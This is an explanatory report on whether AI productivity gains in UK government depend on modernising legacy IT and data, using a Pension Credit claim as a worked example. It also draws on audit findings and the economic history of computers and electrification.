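# AI productivity in government and its dependence on data and IT infrastructure

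## What does the claim say, and what does it rest on?

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer enquiries, draft documents, search guidance, detect fraud and process claims, and governments expect large savings from it. Much government work still runs on old computer systems, and the records an AI tool would need are often in separate databases. Auditors, parliamentary committees and think tanks have argued that AI will bring little benefit until governments replace the systems and repair the records. The United Kingdom is a good place to examine that argument because its departments and auditors publish a lot about the state of government technology, including its shortcomings.

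### A Pension Credit claim

Pension Credit tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners in Great Britain. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs it, received 211,125 applications in the year to March 2026, according to its *Pension Credit applications and awards* (2026). Applying is fairly easy. The online form takes 16 minutes on average, according to DWP's *Nearly fifty thousand extra pensioners receiving vital Pension Credit support* (2025). Most interviewees in Verian's *Pension Credit Journeys* (2026), a set of 70 interviews that DWP commissioned, found the process simpler and quicker than they expected.

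Behind the form, caseworkers retype the pensioner's details into several separate computer systems. The example comes from the *State of digital government review* (2025), for which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gathered the views of more than 500 leaders in 120 public organisations. DSIT used the phrase "digital veneer" for services like this one, which have a modern front end and manual work behind it. The form's designers knew it was incomplete and called it "just one part of the puzzle" in DWP Digital's *How we made Pension Credit applications available online* (2020). According to Government Digital Service's *Apply for Pension Credit beta reassessment*, their eventual aims included replacing the ageing systems that advisers use. Nearly four years after that reassessment, DSIT found that caseworkers were still retyping applicants' details.

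Those ageing systems are legacy systems, meaning they are still in use although they are out of support, very hard to change, or too costly or risky to run. Under the similar official British test, a system counts as legacy if, for example, its supplier has stopped supporting it, nobody can update it, or it is no longer cost-effective. Age alone does not make a system legacy, so a much younger program may qualify before a forty-year-old one that engineers can still change and afford to run. Modernisation means replacing, rewriting or reconnecting legacy systems and repairing the data in them.

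Retyping is also a sign of weak data infrastructure, meaning the records, shared identifiers, standards and connections that let one system find and use what another holds. One common connection is an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. The Home Office and the driver licensing agency built an API that lets officers in 41 police forces view a driver's licence photograph on a handheld device. DSIT reported that this API made roadside checks up to 66% faster and saved more than 500,000 police hours. The connections inside DWP are incomplete. *Digital and data challenges could hamper DWP's fraud strategy, NAO warns* (Dunton, 2025) reported that the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, found that DWP staff cannot view everything the department holds about a claimant.

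Productivity is output per unit of input. For Pension Credit, a sensible measure is correct decisions per staff hour, but this is hard to observe. Applications surged in 2024 after the government tied the Winter Fuel Payment to Pension Credit. DWP assigned 500 extra staff to deal with them and nearly doubled the number of claims it cleared. Without the size of the original team, we can't tell whether output per hour rose. Waiting times still reached 87 working days that December, against a target of 50 (O'Donnell, 2025, *Winter Fuel Payment disaster as DWP 'failed to keep pace'*).

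Correctness matters as much as staff hours in this claim. DWP underpaid the State Pension, the main public pension, to up to 134,000 people. The NAO put the cost at £1.053 billion and attributed the underpayments to repeated human error over many years. Computer Weekly's *Legacy, unautomated IT was root cause of human error in pensions underpayment* traced the errors to caseworkers moving data by hand between systems, some dating from 1988.

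Buying an AI tool for DWP's Pension Credit team would leave the systems behind the form unconnected. Connecting them is a complementary investment, meaning spending on data, processes, skills or systems that raises the return on a new technology. Such spending mostly creates lasting assets without physical form (intangible capital), such as software, clean data, trained staff and redesigned processes. The savings come well after the spending. DWP launched its Service Modernisation Programme in 2022 and expects £2.38 of savings for every £1 spent, but it forecasts a net return only from 2027–28, according to its *Service Modernisation Programme Accounting Officer Assessment (November 2025)* (2025). These forecasts are DWP's own, and they cover new systems and AI tools together, so they don't separate the return on one from the return on the other.

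DWP has already rebuilt how it processes one form, the State Pension claim. In 2013 its staff printed online claims, scanned them and typed them in by hand, according to the NAO's *The impact of legacy ICT* (2013). The department developed a new service in 2018. Within two years the State Pension had become the first benefit that DWP could award and pay with no staff involvement, according to Civil Service (2021), and the share of invited customers who claimed online had risen from 25% to 75%. By May 2021 more than 60% of new applications went through without a caseworker, DWP Digital (2021) reported.

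Both accounts are the government's own, and one was written to mark an award. The two benefits also differ. A person's State Pension depends on a National Insurance record that the state already holds, while Pension Credit depends on income, savings and household circumstances, some of which only the claimant knows. The rules for Pension Credit also add work. For example, some carers qualify only through an extra amount for caring, and to get that amount they must first claim Carer's Allowance, a separate benefit they may never receive. The Work and Pensions Committee of the UK Parliament concluded in July 2025 that, unless the law changes, such differences make it hard to use information given for one benefit to award another. New systems would therefore remove the retyping from a Pension Credit claim, but they would probably remove less of the remaining work than they did for the State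 Pension.

### Stand-alone assistants and connected AI

AI tools differ in how much they depend on other IT systems. A stand-alone assistant drafts, summarises or searches documents without acting in the systems that hold case records. For example, DWP Ask, which the department was developing when DSIT reviewed it, answers questions from jobcentre staff looking for information. Connected AI reads from or writes to the systems officials use to decide cases and make payments. A connected tool for Pension Credit would take the online application, look up the claimant's State Pension, work out the award and enter it, perhaps leaving a caseworker to approve the result.

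The same model can power a stand-alone assistant or connected AI, but connected AI needs far more access. It needs a reliable way to match records to the right person, permission to read those records, a route into each system and a log of every change. A stand-alone assistant needs little beyond a set of documents, although its answers will be outdated if the documents are.

Some tools depend only partly on existing records. DWP's Whitemail Vulnerability Scanning can identify vulnerable people from their incoming letters alone, but helping them still means opening a case record.

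DSIT's review counted 142 AI uses that officials had identified in four large departments. Of these, 52 were digital assistance, draft writing or search, the three most common types. Six were form processing and two were data matching. The categories only roughly separate uses that depend on old systems from those that do not, since a digital assistant may or may not have access to case records, but the counts suggest that departments turned first to work that depends little on those systems.

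Suppose, for illustration, that a caseworker spends 60 minutes on a claim, including 10 writing to the claimant and 20 retyping details. An AI assistant that halves the writing time would save five minutes, about 8% of the total. Removing the retyping would save 20 minutes, or a third. Either saving is cashable, meaning it lowers spending, only if the department then employs fewer people or avoids hiring more.

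By late 2026, the leading AI models can complete, with little help, software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Checking a pensioner's form against written rules is simpler work. But whether a model can access the right records, and whether officials can rely on them, depends on the department using it.

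### Four parts of the claim

The claim comes in weaker and stronger forms. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) makes a cautious version of it, saying that AI needs good data and compatible systems, and that old technology and poor data are putting its adoption "at risk". The think tank Re:State made a stronger claim in May 2026, concluding that the government's ambitions for AI and productivity are unlikely to succeed at scale unless it deals with the condition of its technology, according to Horton's *Public sector reform 'will stall' without legacy IT overhaul* (2026). In early June 2026, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) named legacy systems as one of four barriers to digital government, along with dependence on a few suppliers, dependence on foreign technology, and hype. Its example of hype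 was the government's estimate of £45 billion a year in gains from digitisation.

Behind all these versions lie four statements, and each could be true or false on its own:

1. AI raises productivity in government much more where data and systems are good than where they are poor.
2. Governments have too little good data and too few good systems.
3. Governments that adopt AI without repairing them get the gains late or lose them.
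4. AI cannot carry out the repair itself.

The claim that AI needs good data and systems means that adding AI raises productivity more where data and systems are good than where they are poor. The hypothetical caseworker can illustrate this if repairing the data and systems removes the 20 minutes of retyping and AI can then prepare most of the decision.

| Minutes per claim (invented figures) | Without AI | With AI |
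|---|---|---|
| Old systems and scattered data | 60 | 55 |
| Repaired systems and data | 40 | 20 |

AI saves five minutes on the old systems and 20 on the repaired ones, so in this example AI and repair are complements, meaning that each saves more time when combined with the other. If AI saved as much time on the old systems as on the repaired ones, the claim would be false. A trial that found large gains in correct decisions per staff hour in an office with old systems would count heavily against it. Anyone who compared only the first and last cells of the table would credit AI with saving 40 minutes, when repair alone accounts for 20 of them. A similar mistake could be made with the State Pension, where DWP Digital attributed automatic awards to the reuse of data that the department had already validated, which ordinary software can do. Bodies with good data may also have better managers,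 so a simple comparison between well-equipped and badly equipped offices would probably make the claim look stronger than it is.

There is plenty of evidence that governments fall short, but it is weak. Only 27% of the leaders who answered DSIT's survey believed that their data infrastructure gave them a comprehensive view of their operations, and 70% described their data as poorly coordinated, but these are opinions. DSIT's estimate that legacy systems made up 28% of central government's systems in 2024 also relies on survey answers, and about 15% of respondents could not estimate their share. A better test would identify the tasks where AI could save the most and check whether the records for those tasks are accurate and accessible. If they mostly are, the shortage matters little for AI, even if the rest of the technology is old, because an old system with a dependable API can be good enough.

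The claim covers both delayed gains and lost gains, which a forecaster has to separate. If a saving of £100 million a year arrives five years late, the government forgoes £500 million but eventually reaches the same annual saving, which it never does if the gain is lost. If public bodies that left their old systems alone made large, measured savings as soon as bodies that had rebuilt theirs, that would be evidence against both delay and loss. In October 2026, the NAO's *DWP's approach to innovation* reported "indications of positive impact" on productivity from DWP's experiments, including AI that keeps child maintenance payments flowing and AI that helps produce staff training materials. DWP still runs legacy systems, so some gains do not depend on full modernisation. But DWP had already digitalised child maintenance, and training materials require no case records, so neither example helps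 to decide whether the claim is true. DSIT found that only 8% of AI projects showed measurable benefits, which may mean that the other projects achieved little or that nobody measured what they achieved.

Better models are more likely to overturn the statement that AI cannot do the repair than any other part of the claim. An AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions on a computer, might read each Pension Credit application and type the details into the old systems as a caseworker does. Staff would then spend no time retyping, even though DWP had not replaced the systems. Other tools might rewrite old code or match duplicate records. Routine use of such tools would be evidence against the statement if they cost less than replacement and made no more errors than staff. In correspondence with the Public Accounts Committee about legacy systems, excerpted in Beyond the Vote (2026),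 DSIT described users of AI tools who finished nine months of work in four weeks. This hints at such evidence, but a single result does not establish how the same tools would perform on a system that pays benefits every day, where an error can leave a pensioner short of money for years.

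## How do old systems and poor data limit what an AI tool can do?

To process a benefit claim, a department has to establish who the claimant is, fetch the records the state already holds on her, check that they are hers, apply the rules, pay the award and keep an audit trail. Connected AI relies on the underlying systems for something different at each step, so one weak system can delay a claim that the model could decide in seconds. Suppose a widow with a State Pension, a small private pension and some savings applies for Pension Credit online.

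### From the application to the audit

The tool first needs proof of the widow's identity in a form that the later systems accept. The government is building GOV.UK One Login, a shared sign-in service, to supply this proof and replace many existing services. DSIT cited a 2021 review that found 44 different accounts across government and 190 authorisation services, the programs that determine what a signed-in user may see or do. DWP and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, have also run their own identity checks. According to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023), joining a new sign-in service to many legacy services is hard, and this had already hampered One Login's predecessor, GOV.UK Verify. If the pension system cannot accept the widow's proof of identity, a caseworker has to check it again. The AI tool also needs its own account. An old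 system built for clerks at terminals may be able to give a program only the full access a clerk has or none, and a cautious department would then refuse access.

Her State Pension record is next. DWP keeps State Pension and Pension Credit records in the Pension Services Computer System, which dates from 1988 and, according to the National Audit Office, covered about £109 billion of payments a year. A connected tool would request the record through an API. If a system has no API, engineers can often put extra software in front of it. DSIT reported that HMRC's systems written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, need such software to share data this way. A missing API adds cost and delay, but the department does not always have to replace the system. The Home Office worked with HMRC and DWP to automate residency checks for more than six million people under the EU Settlement Scheme,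 although both departments still run legacy systems.

The cost of connecting systems rises quickly when engineers build each link separately. DSIT found that this is common because many organisations have no standard way of connecting systems. Linking each of ten systems to every other takes 45 links (10 × 9 ÷ 2), whereas with a shared standard each system needs only one connection. Some suppliers of older systems also make it difficult or expensive for councils to get data out through an API.

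When systems aren't linked, staff copy the data out by hand. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* (2025) described this as a repeated exercise that captures the data at a single point in time. The committee was writing about data on service costs, but a copy of claimants' records would go out of date in the same way. Some records are still on paper. According to the UK government's *Upgrading outdated legacy systems*, the Home Office plans to scan and transcribe all birth, death, marriage and civil partnership records for England and Wales by April 2030. Until then, no tool can look up a marriage that appears only in a paper register.

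Overnight batch processing also leaves a tool with old information. Many older systems collect the day's changes and apply them all at night. If the widow reports on Monday morning that her private pension has gone up, a tool that reads her record that afternoon will find the old amount. If three such systems have to update one after another, her claim takes three nights, however fast the model is. This lengthens her wait, but it takes up staff time only if a caseworker has to return to the case.

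The tool must then check that the records it has found are all hers. A shared identifier, such as a National Insurance number, makes this easy. But a council or pension provider may instead list her by name, date of birth and an address that may be out of date. Software can estimate the probability that two records belong to the same person, for example by giving more weight to a match on a rare surname than on a common one. It can do this quickly. DSIT reported that Splink, a free tool from the Ministry of Justice, can link a million records a minute. But if software attached even 1% of a year's Pension Credit applications to the wrong record, DWP would assess about 2,100 people on somebody else's details. Requiring a higher probability before linking records would prevent some of these errors, but caseworkers would have to confirm more of the correct matches.

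To make a decision, the tool needs the rules and all the facts they refer to. The law and the guidance are public, but an old program may also contain rules recorded nowhere else, such as how to round an amount or treat a payment for part of a week. The National Audit Office reported that suppliers hold most of the knowledge of some vulnerable systems, and that departments use extra processes, often manual, to make up for functions the old systems lack. Some working rules are therefore in old code and others are in the habits of staff. If a model follows the published guidance and produces a different award from the old program, the department has to find out which is right before it can rely on either.

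Facts can also be missing. A database from 1988 may have no field for something a later law made relevant, so staff record it in a free-text note or a spreadsheet. Current models read free text well, so a fact in a case file note is a much smaller problem than one nobody recorded. Inconsistent data may do more harm than missing data because nothing prompts anyone to check it. The Public Accounts Committee noted that government has no common data standards. If one system stores weekly income and another stores monthly income, a tool could read the widow's £200 a week as £200 a month. That would understate her income by 77%, and DWP may pay her too much.

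To make a payment, the tool has to write to a system as well as read from it. If the pension system gives other programs no way to enter an award, a caseworker or an AI agent has to type it in through the system's screens. A direct connection needs safeguards too, because if it fails halfway through an instruction, the tool may send the instruction again. The widow could then be paid twice unless the payment system can recognise the repeat. Failures at this step can affect many people at once. DSIT's examples of unreliable systems include a May 2024 incident at HMRC that left half a million people without a Child Benefit payment.

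An auditor, or a widow appealing her award, may ask months later why she received the amount she did. To answer, the department needs her records as they stood on the day of the decision, the version of the rules then in force and a log of every change the tool made. A system that overwrites old values cannot show what her recorded income was at the time. Government finance departments have similar trouble with their own records. Public Finance's *Legacy systems and data issues undermining financial management* (2026) reported a National Audit Office warning about outdated systems and poor data. UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reported that the government has said its financial systems cannot produce annual figures for digital spending. A department that cannot reconstruct an AI tool's decisions will probably have a caseworker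 check each award before paying it, which uses up part of the time the tool saved.

### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law. If a part makes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the speed of the whole job rises by a factor of

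1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Another invented claim needs 60 minutes of staff time: 15 for reading and drafting, and 45 for searching and retyping. An AI tool makes the reading and drafting five times faster, so they take three minutes. Here *p* is 0.25 and *s* is 5, so the whole job becomes 1.25 times faster and takes 48 minutes. Even a tool that read and drafted instantly would leave the 45 minutes of searching and retyping. Linking the systems cuts those 45 minutes to nine.

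| Invented figures | Minutes per claim | Minutes saved | Claims per staff hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old systems, no AI | 60 | – | 1 |
| Old systems with AI | 48 | 12 | 1.25 |
| Linked systems, no AI | 24 | 36 | 2.5 |
| Linked systems with AI | 12 | 48 | 5 |

AI saves 12 minutes whether or not the department has linked its systems, and linking them saves another 36, for a total of 48. Amdahl's law therefore limits how much time AI can save in an office with old systems, but it does not show that this saving depends on replacing or connecting them.

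AI saves 12 minutes per claim on both the old and the linked systems, so a department with a fixed number of claims to decide saves the same amount of staff time on either. The last column of the table shows a tenfold difference in claims per hour, with AI adding a quarter of a claim on the old systems and two and a half on the linked ones, because 12 minutes is a fifth of a 60-minute job but half of a 24-minute job.

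Few departments could fill in such a table with real figures. The Public Accounts Committee found that the civil service has no standard policy for recording staff time. The National Audit Office found that some departments do not understand in detail where working around inflexible systems and poor data raises their costs.

AI saves less time when it can't read the records it needs. Suppose that, once systems are linked, caseworkers still spend nine minutes comparing the widow's records with the rules, and that AI could cut this to two minutes if it could read the records. On the old systems it can't read them, so it still saves only 12 minutes. On the linked systems it saves 19, but only a department with both the AI and the links gets the extra seven minutes. If AI could settle the linked claim with no staff time, it would save the full 24 minutes, twice what it saves on the old systems.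 The time saved therefore depends little on linked systems if the tool only drafts letters, but heavily if it decides claims.

### Errors in several records at once

To settle claims without staff, a department also needs the records to be right, and the chance of an error rises with each source that the tool uses. Suppose a Pension Credit decision draws on four sources, covering identity, State Pension, private pension and savings, and each is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that all four are right is

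0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

About 81% of claims would then have four correct sources, and the other 19% would need a person. If each faulty claim took a caseworker an hour to sort out, staff time would average 11 minutes across all claims. With ten sources instead of four, only 60% of claims would be free of errors. Repairing the data so that each of the four sources was right 99% of the time would cut the share of claims with an error from 19% to 4%.

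These rates are illustrations, and the errors in real records are probably not independent. Someone who has recently moved house or changed her name may have out-of-date details in several places. The share of claims without errors would be 95% if all the errors fell on the same 5% of claimants, and 80% if no claimant had more than one error, so 81% is close to the worst case for four sources of this quality.

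The calculation also assumes that the department can tell which claims contain an error. When two sources disagree, software can send the claim to a caseworker. When the only record of the widow's savings is wrong, there is no mismatch to detect, and her payments will be wrong too. The State Pension underpayments lasted for years because errors went unnoticed in this way. Many other errors are harmless, such as a misspelt street name, which does not change an award. A department planning to automate a benefit would need to know how often its records are wrong in ways that change the amount, and how many of those errors its checks would catch.

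### How common are these problems?

DSIT estimated that 28% of central government's systems were legacy in 2024 by averaging survey answers, which ranged from 10% to 60% between organisations. Answers ranged from about 10% to 70% among police forces and from about 10% to 50% among National Health Service trusts. Unless DSIT weighted the answers by size, the average could be far from the true share. For example, if a small body has six legacy systems out of ten and a large one has 99 out of 990, the average of their percentages is 35%, but only 10.5% of their 1,000 systems are legacy.

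The trend in legacy systems is also uncertain. According to the summary of DSIT's review, the legacy share rose from 26% in 2023 to 28% in 2024, but according to the main text, the number of legacy systems rose by 26%. Both can be true of the same systems only if the total number of systems grew by about 17% in a year. In December 2025, the Public Accounts Committee put legacy systems at about a third of the government's technology.

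The share of government IT that counts as legacy also depends on the definition. DSIT considers its own definition narrower than the one most private firms use. Jason Liggins, who runs a data-centre company that the Cabinet Office part-owns, told MPs that government treats all technology outside the public cloud as legacy, however new it is, according to Computer Weekly's *Questions over size of government’s legacy IT estate pose AI adoption issues* (2025). That definition would make the share much higher, but it would include modern systems that an AI tool could use easily.

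The government has a survey of its old IT systems but no complete register. In 2024 DSIT asked public bodies to score their systems from 1 to 6 on seven criteria, including expired supplier contracts, missing skills and known security weaknesses. It did not ask every body, some of those it asked did not reply, and it left out the Ministry of Defence's systems because they are secret, according to a summary of its letter to the Public Accounts Committee in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The survey also excluded the health service, police and councils. City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems* reported that 319 central government systems were assessed and that nearly a quarter of them were in the highest risk category.

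DSIT suspended this reporting in 2025 because it was a burden on departments. In April 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked how much of the 28% had been repaired or retired since January. The minister had no comprehensive figure, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The government then postponed a fuller data collection from June to autumn 2026, according to the UK government's *Understanding our digital systems*. It has since abolished DSIT.

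A complete register of legacy systems would be a poor guide to where AI will struggle. DSIT told the committee in May 2026 that its severity scores do not reliably indicate where manual workarounds and duplicated staff effort are greatest, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). None of the seven scoring criteria directly measures whether another program can get data out of a system. An old system that raises security concerns may have a good API when a secure, fully supported one has none.

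In DSIT's survey, 70% of leaders called their organisation's data poorly coordinated. Figures like this are weaker still, because each answer is an opinion about a whole organisation. In a separate survey of 76 councils, using and managing data was the weakest area, though the median council neither agreed nor disagreed that its approach was mature. Both surveys suggest that fragmented data is widespread, but they don't provide an error rate that could replace the 95% in the example above.

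The Audit Office of South Australia's *Review of legacy ICT systems* (2026) used lists of applications from nine agencies and found that 195 of 812 applications, or 24%, met the state's criteria for legacy systems. This is close to the British estimate, although the definitions differ and the auditors found that some agencies' lists were incomplete or inaccurate. They left out the health department's applications because there were so many and their ownership was complicated.

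The Audit Office of South Australia also recorded how important the old applications were, which the British 28% figure does not measure. Of the 195 legacy applications, 148 were key business applications, and three of the nine agencies reported that all their key applications were legacy. In those three agencies, a connected AI tool would have to work with a legacy system in every important service, even though three-quarters of the applications across the nine agencies were not legacy.

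One of these systems holds the records of vulnerable children and their families. The state's Department for Child Protection introduced it in 2009, two decades after DWP's pension system, but it is already past the end of its supplier's normal support. The department told the auditors that staff enter the same data more than once and rely on supplementary systems to do their core work. An AI tool with access only to the main system could write a fluent summary of a child's case that omits what a social worker recorded elsewhere.

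## Why did computers take so long to show up in productivity figures?

If an AI tool saves little until a department repairs the systems around it, earlier technologies should have followed a similar path, and computers seemed to. Computing power in use in the United States rose more than a hundredfold between 1970 and the early 1990s, yet output per hour grew more slowly than it had before 1970. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and economists now call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

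### Four explanations

Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, sorted the explanations then on offer into mismeasurement, lags, redistribution and mismanagement.

One explanation is mismeasurement, meaning that computers were already raising output but statisticians failed to count it. Cash machines, for example, let people withdraw money at midnight, but the national accounts barely valued this convenience. The machines could even lower a bank's measured output, because customers wrote fewer cheques. Service industries owned more than 80% of information technology (IT), and their output is the hardest to measure. When Martin Baily and Robert Gordon reworked the figures for finance, insurance and property, they added 2.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1973 and 1987. Sceptics replied that service had got worse by many measures.

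The gains could also have been real but delayed. Many executives in one survey expected to wait up to five years for IT to pay off, and Brynjolfsson's earlier research found that IT spending had its strongest effects on a firm's organisation two to three years later.

Computers might instead help one firm take customers from another and leave total output unchanged. This would explain flat national figures, but not why studies found no gain inside the firms that bought the computers. Gary Loveman, for instance, estimated that IT added roughly nothing to output across 60 business units.

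Mismanagement could explain those results, if managers bought computers that were not worth the money or let the time they saved go unused. Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt estimated that an extra dollar spent on IT in manufacturing produced about 80 cents of value. Among 138 medical supply wholesalers, the heaviest investors in IT tended to perform either very well or very badly. Some researchers suggested that computers amplified the effects of a firm's existing management, whether good or bad.

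A forecast depends on which explanation is right. If the gains are mismeasured, they already exist, and if they lag, they will arrive later, but if the explanation is redistribution or mismanagement, there may be no gains to wait for. Brynjolfsson thought mismeasurement might account for most of the gap. He also calculated that computers were too small a part of the economy for anyone to expect a visible effect. IT capital equalled about 10% of national output, so if it earned 20% a year, it raised output by 2%. The country had built up that capital over about 30 years, so the contribution to growth was less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

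### Electric motors in American factories

The economic historian Paul David described a precedent in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but productivity in American factories rose little as a result until the 1920s.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand near the shaft regardless of the order of the work, and the building had to be strong enough to support it. Even to run a single machine, the owner had to keep the coal fires burning, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. Some owners replaced the steam engine with electric motors, but they often saved less than they had hoped.

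In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) traced the change from shafts and belts to separate motors between 1880 and 1930. For much of that time, factories used "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. Firms could often add these motors to the equipment they already had. "Unit drive" gave every machine its own motor, so firms could do without the heavy shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order materials moved through the plant. David and Wright (1999) explained in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that firms could also change one part of the factory without stopping the rest.

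Owners had good reason to delay, because their old plants still worked and replacing them did not pay. Electricity became much cheaper in real terms only after about 1914, as large power stations and regional networks spread. In 1919 more than half of American manufacturing plants still had no electricity, according to *The Productivity J-Curve*, a set of slides by Syverson (2022). Electricity already supplied just over half of the sector's power, so larger plants had presumably converted first. By 1929 it supplied nearly 80%.

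The gains then came quickly. Total factor productivity (TFP), output relative to labour and capital combined, had grown by less than 1% a year in manufacturing for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

David and Wright attribute the productivity surge of the 1920s to electrification combined with changes in the labor market, at a time when firms were investing heavily in new plant. Immigration from Europe averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws cut it off. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Firms hired more carefully and kept workers longer, which suited plants where one unreliable worker could disrupt the whole flow.

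A department that adds an AI assistant to an unchanged process is like a factory owner who bought an electric motor but kept the old drive belts. A manufacturer, however, could keep its old plant running until a new one was ready, whereas a benefits agency has to move every existing claimant's record into the new system without missing a payment.

### The revival of the 1990s

Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5% a year from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, and by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004. By 2004, output per hour was about 12% higher than it would have been at the old rate.

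To divide the credit, economists used growth accounting:

growth in output per hour = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + growth from workers' skills + growth in TFP

They can apply the first term to computers alone. If computers account for 4% of all income and the stock of computers per hour worked grows by 15% a year, computers contribute 0.6 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour.

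Productivity growth rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel credited IT with about two-thirds of that increase. Firms' use of more hardware, software and communications equipment accounted for nearly half a point, and faster progress in making computers and chips for about a quarter of a point.

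Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh found an acceleration of about the same size in *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000). They attributed about half a point to more capital per hour, much of it IT, and about 0.6 points to TFP, while slower growth in workers' skills subtracted about 0.1 points. They found rapid progress among computer makers but little evidence that it had raised TFP among computer users.

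Both pairs assumed that computers earn a normal return, because the formula uses capital's share of income to estimate what an extra machine adds to output. If a firm wasted its money on computers, they would still be counted as contributing to output, and the waste would appear as lower TFP. The estimates therefore depend on computers having been a normal investment, which the method cannot test.

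Gordon, who had helped to correct the figures for finance, doubted that computers had done much for the firms that used them. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), he found that productivity growth was 1.35 percentage points higher in 1995–99 than in 1972–95, and attributed 0.54 points of the increase to the business cycle. He traced the rest to the manufacture of durable goods, including computers, and found no revival in the other 88% of the private economy. Productivity kept growing quickly through the 2001 recession, which counted against the cyclical part of his argument. His broader view, that computers mattered less than electricity or the car, looked stronger after 2004. American productivity growth fell to about 1.3% a year between 2005 and 2015, and Syverson's slides show slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries, averaging 0.9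 points a year.

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, then questioned whether the paradox had ever gone away. They compared 387 American manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009. Industries that invested more in IT raised output per worker much faster, but nearly all the difference came from the 28 that made computers. Among the other 359, those that invested heavily gained a lead of a few percentage points in the late 1990s and had lost it by 2009. On a second measure, based on the use of 17 advanced manufacturing technologies, the lead was larger in the 1980s and 1990s but stopped growing after 1999.

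In the industries where output per worker did rise faster, output was falling relative to other industries, and employment was falling even faster. If output falls by 10% and the workforce by 20%, output per worker rises by 12.5%. Acemoglu and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with a computer revolution, because an industry whose costs fall should sell more.

That puzzle matters less for a public agency. The number of Pension Credit claims depends on the law and on how many pensioners apply, so a successful AI tool would reduce staff hours while output stayed much the same. The fading gains are a more serious warning. However, the comparison covers only manufacturing, and because it compares heavy users with light users, it would miss any gain that computers brought to both.

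### Computers and reorganised firms

National averages combine firms that used computers well with firms that did not. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt separated them in *Computing Productivity* (2003), which followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers raised output about as much as any ordinary investment of the same cost. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times greater. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the increase to changes the firms had made to their organisation in the meantime.

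In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), they and Timothy Bresnahan examined those changes by surveying about 300 large firms on their use of teams, workers' freedom to choose their own methods, and staff skills. The link between computers and higher productivity was strongest in firms that had skilled staff and let them make decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitt had already warned in *Beyond the Productivity Paradox* (1998) that a firm could be worse off if it bought computers but kept its old ways of working.

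Stock market values suggest how much the changes that accompanied computers cost or were worth. Syverson cites an estimate that each dollar of computer hardware and software was associated with about $12 of a firm's market value, with a standard error of $4. Since installing a computer does not make it 12 times as valuable, most of the extra $11 probably reflects redesigned processes and training, or the fact that valuable firms buy more computers.

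The same ambiguity weakens the survey evidence. Firms were not randomly assigned to reorganise, and the researchers recorded working practices only once, in the mid-1990s, so better management could explain both the reorganisation and the productivity. The studies measured teams, decision-making and skills, but not whether old systems or scattered records had held firms back. They support the idea that a new technology needs complementary investment, but they do not show that data and systems are the investment that matters most.

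### Does the history apply to government?

The Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom told the Chinese business news service Yicai that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet all had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years (高, 2026). Flat productivity figures today are therefore compatible with large gains from AI later, but they aren't evidence that those gains will come, because Bloom's examples are all technologies that succeeded.

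Suppose 20 much-praised technologies make no visible difference in their first five years, and five of them later transform the economy. A historian who studied only those five would conclude that success always follows early disappointment, when the true rate was one in four. Supersonic airliners carried passengers for 27 years without changing how most people travel, and they rarely appear in histories of delayed gains.

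AI has better prospects than a technology picked at random from such a list. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has the three marks of a general-purpose technology: people use it widely, it leads to further inventions, and it keeps improving. But the category is loose. David and Wright complained that economists had put so many inventions in it, including lasers, that history might be too short to have contained that many revolutions.

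Competition also accounted for some of the productivity growth. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found in 2006 that almost all the growth in labour productivity in American retailing during the 1990s came from more productive shops opening and less productive ones closing. If two shops each use 100 staff hours, and one serves 100 customers while the other serves 200, they average 1.5 customers per staff hour. If the slower shop closes and the faster one takes on its staff and has them work the same way as its own, the average rises by a third, to two, even though neither shop has improved.

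Competition can also change the firms that survive. Stephen Roach, whose work Brynjolfsson reviewed, argued that manufacturers made better use of computers than service firms did because international competition left them less room for slack.

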